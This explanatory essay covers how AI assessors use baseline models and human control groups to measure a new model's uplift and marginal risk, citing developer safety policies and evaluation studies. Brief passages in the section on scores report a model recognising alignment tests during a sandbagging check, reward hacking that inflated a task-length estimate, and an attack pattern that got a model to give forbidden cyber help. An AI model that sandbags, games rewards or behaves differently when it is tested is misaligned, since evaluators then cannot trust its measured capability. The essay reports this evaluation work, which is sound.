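# Using a baseline model to measure the added capability and risk of a new AI model

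## What a baseline comparison measures

A baseline comparison measures what a new AI model adds to the abilities that people, or earlier models, already have. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use it mostly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

A new model's score of 40% on a test of hazardous laboratory work means very little without a baseline. The model adds little capability if people with a search engine already score 45% and last year's model scored 39%, but it adds a lot if those people score 5% and no earlier model scored above 10%.

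OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, reports the company's own tests of two models. One test had 108 questions, each asking how to fix a laboratory protocol that contained a serious error. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 54%, so a model that scored 40% would be just below a typical scientist. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below both human figures, and o3, an older model, scored highest among them.

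The *candidate model* is the new model under assessment. The *baseline* is whatever an assessor compares it with, which may be people without AI, the tools of a given date, or another model. A *baseline model* is a baseline that is an AI model, usually an earlier or weaker one. *Uplift* is how much the candidate changes what a person or system can achieve, measured against a stated baseline. *Absolute risk* is the total expected harm in a given situation, and *marginal risk* is the difference in risk between a situation with the candidate and the baseline situation.

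Other writers use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean help for people who intend real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and then only for a change in performance from one model version to the next. So readers of a claim of "low uplift" have to check whose performance changed and what it was compared with.

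### Differences and ratios

If 40% of people succeed at a task with the candidate model and 20% succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points by subtraction or twofold by division. Both figures are correct, but neither alone is enough to recover the two success rates.

The ratio of two success rates doesn't show how many more attempts succeed. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 20% to 40% are both twofold, but among 1,000 people who try, the first means 10 more successes and the second means 200. The difference in percentage points gives the size of the increase but not how common success already was. Rises from 20% to 40% and from 75% to 95% are both 20 points, but in the second case most attempts already succeeded, and the main change is that failures fell from one in four attempts to one in twenty.

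The gap in percentage points and the ratio can rank results in opposite orders. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) planned its laboratory trial assuming success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, while forecasters expected 12.0% and 27.0%. The assumed rates have a larger gap than the forecast rates (21.6 points against 15) but a smaller ratio (2.15 against 2.25).

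Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure. They divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone:

U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

One argument for using a ratio is that it has no unit, so assessors can compare it across tasks, whether the underlying measure is accuracy, speed or a quality rating. This seems too optimistic for ratings, because a ratio only makes sense where zero means none of what is being measured. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a doubling, but if the scale is relabelled 0 to 4, the same improvement runs from 1 to 3 and is a tripling.

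When people alone score zero, U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before, which they think deserves the highest level of scrutiny. This is sensible in principle, but in a small trial the warning can depend on one participant. If 3 of 10 people succeed with the model and 0 of 10 succeed without it, U is infinite, but it would be 3 if one unaided person had succeeded.

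Published headlines often give only the ratio of the two success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That ratio is consistent with a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%. If assessors publish both success rates with their uncertainty, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

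The choice between relative and absolute uplift also affects which users look most worrying. Relative uplift alone would rank novices highest. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that states and similarly equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they are already so capable. A modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms when such a group combines it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

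### People, models and the world

Assessors make three different comparisons, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One type of baseline comparison is between people who have access to a model and people who don't. In a study of this type by Zhang and colleagues, participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had access to several leading models of the time, and the others had ordinary web search with its AI summaries disabled. A study like this measures uplift to people directly, but only for the tasks it includes, which in this case were all done at a computer. Chan and colleagues say laboratory studies have found that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies.

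One kind of baseline comparison tests one model against another on the same tasks, as OpenAI did with the gpt-oss models and o3. Such tests are quick to repeat and need no volunteers, but they leave out the person who would be using the model. That omission matters, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using models.

For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that any uplift study include at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Suppose people score 20% alone, the AI scores 50% alone, and people with the AI score 40%. The AI has doubled people's score, but they still do worse with it than it does alone. An assessor who tested only the AI alone would overstate what these people could achieve with it, though perhaps not what more practised users could.

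Part of that gap comes from *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computation or further training. Elicitation depends heavily on the *scaffold* (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a scaffolded system for planning gene editing that junior researchers used to carry out successful experiments, and note that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model. *Safeguards*, such as trained refusals and filters, can reduce the ability a model shows because they are meant to stop it from giving harmful help, but they do not always work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses. A score therefore describes a model in a particular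 set-up, and a comparison of two models must include the set-up used for each.

**The world with the model released against the world without it.** This is the comparison that marginal risk refers to. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behaviour over a set period. In symbols, with p(ω) for the probability of an outcome ω and h(ω) for the harm it does:

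R = Σ p(ω) · h(ω)

marginal risk = R(with the candidate) − R(baseline situation)

Under this definition, a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment even if the model stays the same. For biological threats, Chan and colleagues write that risk also depends on who the users are, their expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place.

Studies of people and tests of models provide evidence for this last comparison by helping to estimate how likely a given person is to succeed. To get from capability to expected harm, an estimate must also account for how many people will try, what else they could have used, and how well society's defences would hold, none of which these studies and tests can show.

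The gpt-oss models scored below o3 on the protocol test, so a comparison of the models shows no gain. But OpenAI published the weights of the gpt-oss models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can run and alter them on their own machine, whereas it offered o3 only through its own services, where it could monitor use and cut users off. Publishing a model's weights could therefore raise risk even though no score went up. Conversely, a model that gives large uplift in a trial with its refusals switched off may add little risk if the developer then restricts access to it.

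### Why assessors use relative measures

Older industries often set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

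A limit like that is useful only if someone can estimate the risk and compare it with the limit. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that this is hard for AI because catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend on context, and there is too little empirical evidence about them. They argue that relative risk can still allow meaningful comparisons when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

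Simple arithmetic shows why. Let the expected harm in a year be the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. Perhaps nobody knows whether there will be 10 attempts or 1,000. If the candidate doubles the chance of success and leaves the rest alone, expected harm doubles in either case, so the ratio survives the ignorance. The amount of added harm does not, because it is a hundred times larger with 1,000 attempts than with 10. The relative measure is easier to get because it leaves out the number that nobody knows, and whoever has to decide whether the added harm is tolerable still needs that number. (It also assumes that the model does not itself tempt more people to try.)

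Most developers use a different shortcut called a *capability threshold*, a preset level of dangerous capability at which they must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues say this uses capability as a proxy for risk, and object that it often neglects external factors such as the threat landscape. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the more traditional approach, in which an organisation estimates risk directly and compares it with a predefined limit. It also suggests that such limits could help set capability thresholds.

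Capability thresholds still require a baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues note that OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done without the model, so evaluators must establish that before they can apply the test.

### From railways to open models

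The idea of comparing a new system's risk with that of existing systems is older than modern AI. A principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as a precedent for marginal risk.

France has a closely related rule, GAME ("at least equivalent overall"). According to an earlier guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, a decree of May 2003 imposed the rule on new urban guided transport. STRMTG's current guide, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), requires the reference system to have run for at least two years, without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. The systems must also be comparable, so a metro is compared with a metro and a tram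 with a tram. Designers must account for advances in good practice since the reference system was built, and equivalence to a system with unsatisfactory safety does not justify putting a new one into service.

A new tram line may prevent road deaths by drawing people out of their cars. Under the guide, STRMTG does not let designers count that benefit, because doing so would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. GAME therefore compares one transport system with another, rather than the world with and without the new line, and deliberately leaves out part of the line's effect.

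In AI, marginal risk became prominent through the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises a policy brief's call to consider the risk of open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted to explain why researchers kept failing to resolve their disagreements. For example, if one researcher shows that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and another replies that the same information is on the internet, they cannot settle the disagreement without a shared baseline.

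Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give the evidence for what open models add to that risk.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and simpler face-swapping tools had caused harm for years, but users could tune open models to a specific person, non-experts could operate them, and many ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers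 already had good tools, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That second judgement dates from February 2024 and concerns the models of that time. The researchers expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences did.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its framework for assessing marginal risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. According to the paper, this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society. The paper acknowledges that its framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of yet.

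Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either the status quo or a hypothetical alternative, such as releasing the same model through a restricted service. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' baselines include human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen add that developers are inconsistent in specifying whether their baseline is fixed at a time before modern AI or changes as more capable models become available. Because baselines vary in these ways, two companies that both report a low marginal risk can mean quite different things by it.

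## When a safety assessment needs a baseline model

Some safety assessments need no baseline model at all. It depends on the claim that the assessment has to support.

| Claim | What to set the candidate against | Is a baseline model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | A pass mark fixed in advance | No |
| The model gives meaningful uplift | The same tasks without the candidate | Only if people's existing tools include AI models |
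| The model's safeguards withstand attack | An attacker of stated skill and budget | No |
| The model is no more dangerous than its predecessor | The predecessor, under comparable conditions | Yes |

A claim that a model cannot do something doesn't need another model as a baseline. It may still involve a human baseline, because developers often set the pass mark by how well human experts perform.

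OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluators test into three groups. Claims about *capability elicitation* cover whether a model can plausibly do something, claims about *safeguard performance* cover how well its protections hold up, and claims of *comparison* cover how different models perform under equivalent conditions. Uplift to people doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because OpenAI's comparisons are between models. OpenAI also leaves aside misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions.

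OpenAI recommends a different set-up for each kind of claim, so a score that supports one claim may not support another. For a capability claim, it recommends the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably have. For a comparison, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and using either one shared harness or a small set chosen beforehand. GPT-5.5, for example, performs better on OpenAI's long cyber exercises when the harness uses compaction, a way of preserving important context as the interaction grows. A shared harness without compaction could still allow a fair comparison between two models, but GPT-5.5's score would understate what it can do.

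A predecessor's old score is usually not enough for a comparison with a new model, because the difference between their scores might come from a change in the test. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take a person. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

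### Why "cannot" is hard to show

A failed test shows only that the model failed with the tools and budget it had, not that it cannot do the task. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one cyber exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to treat a score like this as a lower bound on capability.

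A low success rate can also matter if an attacker can afford many attempts and can tell which worked. If each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminal groups could pay. For this reason, OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

Scores can be too low for other reasons. The model may refuse the task, the task may be impossible because a file is missing, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making it clear that high scores might block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but Apollo found signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but this awareness makes them less so.

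Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's task length at roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Comparing two models removes such errors only if the errors affect both models equally. If an older model had also gained credit through shortcuts, correcting only GPT-5.4's result would have made GPT-5.4's lead look too small.

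Evaluators testing a claim about safeguards need a strong attack more than they need a second model. Experts at the UK institute found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden cyber help on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that reused the pattern throughout an interaction. A test with simple prompts would have shown only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. Evaluators need a second model only if the developer claims that the new safeguards are at least as strong as the old ones, because they then have to attack both sets of safeguards.

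### When models score near the top

Many tests can rule out a dangerous ability because they are easier than the dangerous task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of finding security flaws in short snippets of code, which is much easier than finding them in realistic software. A model that fails on the snippets is very unlikely to manage the real task, but one that finds every flaw in them may still fail on realistic software.

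A test is *saturated* when the best models score close to full marks. It can then no longer rule out that these models have the ability it measures, although their scores don't prove that they have it. The developer can write a harder test, but at first nobody may know what score on it should cause concern. If an earlier model has been widely used and evaluators know something about its effects, they can use its score on the new test as a point of reference.

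The old test can't provide that comparison, because saturation also hides differences between models. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, none of which takes a skilled person more than an hour. A model that can handle tasks of up to two hours and one that can handle tasks of up to twenty would both score 100%, so a developer relying on the test would report no increase in capability.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a useful benchmark separates models of different ability, whatever their absolute scores. When a benchmark no longer does this, developers typically make a harder version or look for new tasks. They then have to run the baseline model on the new tasks too, so they need to keep it usable.

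### Comparing with existing models

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its account mainly describes what its member companies do. It distinguishes three methods.

A *relative capability assessment* compares the candidate's scores with those of models that developers have already evaluated. It takes days, and the Forum considers it often sufficient for models that are behind the frontier (the most capable models of the time) or only slightly better than their predecessors. A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a particular skill that experts believe an attacker would need to cause severe harm, such as the laboratory skill that a novice lacks. It can take a few days to a couple of weeks. A *threat simulation* covers a larger part of the attack. For example, novices might work through a safe version of it with and without the model. Only the relative capability assessment depends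 on a baseline model.

The Frontier Model Forum gives two ways such a comparison can show that a candidate's risk is acceptable. The candidate may be less capable than a model the developer has already judged safe without safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model that is safe because of specific safeguards, provided the developer gives the candidate similar safeguards.

These comparisons become less reliable near a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60% and a measurement could be wrong by 10 points. A model that rises from 10% to 15% is still far below the threshold even with the largest error, but if a model rises from 52% to 57%, its true score could be 67%. The Forum adds that many developers may decide in advance that a certain gain in score, or a certain length of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold seems.

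NIST AI 800-1, a set of guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends comparing a planned model with existing ones even before training it. It suggests forecasting the planned model's dangerous abilities from *proxy models*, which are deployed models with similar capabilities. It recommends proxies that many people have used and studied, because these offer evidence of actual misuse and of how well safeguards worked. Weaker models are also useful, because if one already presents a misuse risk, the developer knows to make that risk a priority when testing its stronger successor.

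The developer then records which proxies it used and how far it expects the new model to differ from them. It should also judge how uncertain this forecast is. If the forecast does not rule out a need for stronger protection, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing more often during training and planning more safeguards. Suppose a proxy scored 30% on a test, the developer expects its next model to score between 35% and 60%, and the level of concern is 50%. The developer should prepare now for a score of 50% or more, even though the model may score lower.

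Proxy models also help developers interpret tests run after training. The institute recommends checking test results against what people have done with the proxies, since a high score may matter little in practice. Developers should also estimate marginal risk against a baseline of the tools attackers already have, including existing models. For chemical and biological risks, detailed profiles of possible attackers are mainly needed when a model may extend what malicious actors can do. In other cases, a simpler comparison with proxies is typically enough.

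All of this comes from the second public draft. NIST announced it in January 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and invited comments until 15 March of that year. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, since its news list in June 2026 included the second draft but no final text. Its newer documents are narrower and concern how to run or analyse tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2, and AI 800-3 deals with statistical uncertainty in benchmark results. The 2025 draft therefore still seems to be the place to look for NIST's advice on marginal risk.

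### When a baseline model is unnecessary or misleading

**The candidate is far below the threshold.** The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip these assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad tests. Some developers also exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model is specialised in a relevant way, for instance because its training data was mostly biological sequences.

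But a model can be well below the frontier without being well below the threshold. If the best models score 90% on a test and the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 60% is far behind the best models but still above the threshold. The Forum published its account in April 2025, and relying on a model's distance from the frontier becomes less safe as the best models improve. Measuring its distance from the threshold avoids this problem.

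**The candidate can do something that no earlier model could.** The Forum mentions computer use and extended reasoning as new abilities that may need separate assessment, even if the model scores lower than its predecessors on traditional benchmarks. A model that can guide laboratory work in a new way may also deserve thorough testing. Older benchmarks contain no tasks that test the new ability, so comparing scores on them would not reveal the change. Not every new ability matters, however. Experts may decide, for example, that a longer context (the amount of text a model can handle at once) does not let an attacker do anything new.

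Being no worse than a baseline does not make a new model acceptable if nobody has judged the baseline's own risk acceptable. The same is true of trams and metros under France's GAME rule, where being no worse than an unsafe predecessor is not enough. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats a relative score as evidence about misuse only when it is combined with other evidence about the model or people used as the baseline. The EU Code of Practice calls a model a *safe reference model* only if its risks count as acceptable.

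### A decision procedure

An assessor can work through these questions in order:

1. What claim does the assessment have to support? If it is only that the model cannot do X, or that its safeguards hold, test that directly.
2. Is the candidate far below the threshold, even after strong elicitation and an allowance for error? If so, a fixed test is enough.
3. Does the candidate have a relevant ability that the proposed baseline lacked? If so, ask experts what it could enable and test it separately.
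4. Has someone judged the baseline model's risk acceptable, and with which safeguards? If not, use the comparison only to measure change.
5. Do the tests still separate the two models? If not, run both on harder ones.
6. Is the candidate close to the threshold, or clearly ahead of the baseline? If so, go on to bottleneck tests or a threat simulation.

Alder is the first of three invented models whose developers have all set a threshold of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It is a small customer service model that scores 12%, or 18% after the assessors add tools and a larger budget. Allowing 10 points for error raises the score to 28%. Because this is still below the threshold and Alder has no new abilities relevant to the risk, the assessors stop at question 2 without testing any other model.

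Birch is an update to a model that its developer judged acceptable with filters in place, and it will have the same filters. The developer wants to claim that Birch is no more dangerous than its predecessor. On an older, easier test, the predecessor scored 96% and Birch scores 97%, but the test is saturated and can't show much difference between them. The assessors therefore run both models on the troubleshooting test, where the predecessor scores 30% and Birch scores 52%. This comparison does not support the developer's claim, so the assessors run bottleneck tests on Birch.

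Cedar scores slightly below its predecessor on every general benchmark, but it can watch live video of an experiment and correct the person doing it. The predecessor is a poor baseline because it could not process video and its developer released it without assessing its biological risk. The assessors ask biosecurity experts which obstacles live correction might remove, and then compare people who have Cedar with people who have only the tools already available to them.

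## Choosing the baseline

A model's measured uplift depends on what assessors compare it with. Suppose they ask five groups of novices to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. All five groups can search the internet, and four also each have a different AI model. The success rate is 10% with the internet only, 20% with a model from 2023, 35% with the developer's previous model, 38% with the best open-weight model and 40% with the new model.

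| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Candidate's uplift | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 30 points | 4.0 | about 30 |
| A 2023 model | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 | about 80 |
| The previous model | 35% | 5 points | 1.14 | about 1,500 |
| The best open-weight model | 38% | 2 points | 1.05 | about 9,300 |

The last column shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

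The candidate adds 30 points for a novice who would otherwise have no AI, but only 2 points for one who would otherwise use the best open-weight model. Assessors could detect the 30-point difference with about 60 volunteers, but would need more than 18,000 to detect the 2-point difference. So to compare two models of similar ability, they will generally have to test the models without volunteers.

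### Six possible baselines

A comparison with **internet search only** shows what AI as a whole adds to a person's abilities. It is expensive because assessors have to recruit volunteers and keep them from using AI. Search engines now show AI summaries, which Zhang and colleagues had to disable in their trial, and a frustrated participant can open a chatbot on a phone. If some of the control group do this, their success rate rises and the measured uplift is too small. The comparison can also exaggerate a single release's importance. In the example, the candidate gets credit for all 30 points, although novices could already get 28 of them from a model that anyone can download.

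Using **the tools of a set date** as the baseline shows how much has changed since then. The result depends heavily on the date. The candidate adds 20 points to what novices could do with a 2023 model, but about 30 if the date is so early that they would have had no useful chatbot. The main difficulty is reproducing what people had then. Assessors can still run a 2023 model if someone kept its weights, but developers withdraw old models from their services, and nobody can recreate the internet of 2021 for volunteers. Assessors must also decide which scaffold to use with an old model. A 2023 model in a 2026 scaffold may do better than anything people had in 2023, which would make the candidate's uplift look too small.

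**The developer's previous model** is usually the easiest baseline to test, because the developer already has the weights, the test software and staff who know the model well. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Safety Institute, which assessed an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against an earlier one. This comparison shows what an upgrade changes for people who would otherwise keep using the old model. The measured uplift depends partly on how often the developer releases models. If ability rises by 20 points in a year, a developer that releases one model reports an uplift of 20 points, while a developer that releases four equal updates reports 5 points each time. Readers who see only the latest 5 points may miss the 20-point rise over the year.

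**A smaller model of the same family** shows what the extra size adds, if the developer trained both models on similar data with similar methods. It is cheap to run, and the same test software normally works for both. But the comparison leaves out any gains over earlier models that the two share. Suppose the smaller model in the example scored 37%. The candidate would show an uplift of 3 points even though both models are well ahead of anything from 2023. The smaller model may also be new, with no record of how people have used or misused it. It's a useful baseline for deciding which size to release, but a poor one for judging whether the family as a whole is dangerous.

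**The strongest publicly available model** comes closest to showing what a new release would add to the tools people can already use, which is what many developers want to know, but it is difficult to test properly. If it belongs to a competitor, the assessor usually has to reach it through a paid service, where filters may block some test questions and the provider may change the model without notice. Using the competitor's published scores avoids the expense, but Williams and colleagues warn that such scores may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do.

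**The strongest open-weight model** shows what a person could do with a model that no company can monitor or withdraw. Assessors can download it, train it further to remove its refusals, and keep a copy for years. The largest open models need expensive hardware, however, so a trial on a well-equipped cluster may overstate what an attacker with a laptop could do. The baseline also has to be the open model that is strongest at the task being tested. The open model that leads a general ranking may be mediocre at biology, and using it as the baseline there would make the candidate's uplift look larger than it is.

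### Fixed and moving baselines

A *fixed baseline* is tied to a set date or to the absence of modern AI, so it does not change as new models appear. A *moving baseline* includes the most capable models available at the time of the assessment. Alaga and Chen call these pre-AI and post-AI baselines, but their names can mislead because a fixed baseline may include AI. For example, a baseline can be fixed to the best models of 2023, and even one fixed to the tools of 2021 would include GPT-3.

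In the example, internet search and the 2023 model are fixed baselines. The best open-weight model and the developer's previous model are moving baselines, because new releases replace them. Suppose a new open-weight model reaches 45% next year. The candidate's uplift over the best open-weight model would fall from 2 points to minus 5, although the candidate had not changed. Its uplift over internet search would still be 30 points.

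The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as one between *static historical standards* and *marginal risk assessments*. Under a static standard, a developer sets its risk threshold at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. Under a marginal assessment, the developer considers what the model adds to what is already possible. The labels are slightly confusing because a comparison with the tools of 2023 also measures a margin, and the two approaches differ only in whether the baseline moves.

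A static standard gives developers a clear and consistent benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum objects that such a standard could hold a developer back if others continue with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide standards. Another objection is that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

A baseline defined by the absence of AI accounts for outside changes better than one that freezes every tool at a given date. Suppose new laboratory kits make the procedure easier, so that 15% of novices now succeed with internet search alone, up from 10%. An assessor who compares the candidate's 40% success rate with the old 10% attributes 5 percentage points to the candidate that came from the kits. Testing a new control group without AI under today's conditions corrects this error.

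The objection about competition concerns what a developer must do once its model crosses a threshold. A developer can measure and publish the 30 points without promising any particular response. The competitive disadvantage comes from the safeguards or delays that a policy requires in response to the result, so a developer worried about competitors has a reason to argue over those, but not to stop measuring against a fixed baseline.

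Marginal assessments respond to changes in the world, but they are vulnerable to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which small permitted increases add up. The Forum also points out that an irresponsible developer could release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone else. In the example, a careless release of the 38% model reduces the candidate's apparent contribution to 2 points. The Forum leaves the choice between the two approaches open and calls for more consistent practice across the industry.

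### Baselines in developers' thresholds

Developers also choose between a fixed and a moving baseline when they write their capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and quotes many of their thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic name dates in some of theirs, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mostly refer to whatever tools exist at the time.

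| Developer | Version | What the wording compares the model with | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biology and chemistry: the tools of 2021. AI self-improvement: researchers in 2024. Cyber: "existing bottlenecks" | Fixed for the first two; no date for cyber |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Novel weapons: for example, the best AI models of 2023. Known weapons: nothing named. AI research: progress without significant help from AI | Fixed where named |
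| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | A world without generative AI | Fixed |
| Meta | February 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Moving |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Moving |

The wording for the last four companies dates from 2025, and they may have revised it since.

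**OpenAI** still appears to measure biological assistance against the tools of 2021. Under the second version of its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the framework dates back to 2023.

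But OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2021 wording.

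In the 2021 baseline, "unlimited access" suggests that the comparison group should have every tool available that year, perhaps including paid journals and specialist software. If assessors use a control group of volunteers who have only an ordinary search engine, they may overstate uplift as the threshold defines it.

OpenAI's other thresholds use different baselines. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage that compares a model's effect on AI research with researchers' "2024 baseline". The High threshold for cyber capabilities depends on whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, but it doesn't specify when those bottlenecks must have existed. If an earlier model has already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that the new model doesn't remove it.

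**Anthropic** names a baseline for some thresholds but not others. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for existing ones. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) had revised this threshold in May to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

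The threshold for existing weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but no baseline is specified. The candidate in the example might help significantly compared with internet search but hardly at all compared with the best open-weight model. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. The 2026 policy mentions 2023 only as an example, and only for novel weapons, so an outside reader cannot be sure that the 2023 baseline applies to both existing and novel weapons.

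For automated AI research, Anthropic uses the pace of past progress as a baseline. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose the effective scale of AI systems normally grows 9-fold in a year. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, so the scale grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. This baseline can stay fixed as models improve, but it becomes harder to estimate once AI contributes to nearly all research, because nobody can observe what the pace would have been without AI.

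Google DeepMind compares additional expected harm with a "baseline without generative AI", according to version 3.0 of its policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The 30-point figure is therefore the relevant one for its biological threshold. But a developer can use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how to protect it. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's policy also allows the company to adjust security levels when public models with weaker security have similar capabilities.

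Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Williams and colleagues note that a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model", and that Meta doesn't clearly explain how it applies this test. Read literally, the test depends on the order in which models appear. The first model that makes a scenario possible can be critical, but an equally capable model that comes out a month later cannot, because people could already carry out the scenario with the first one.

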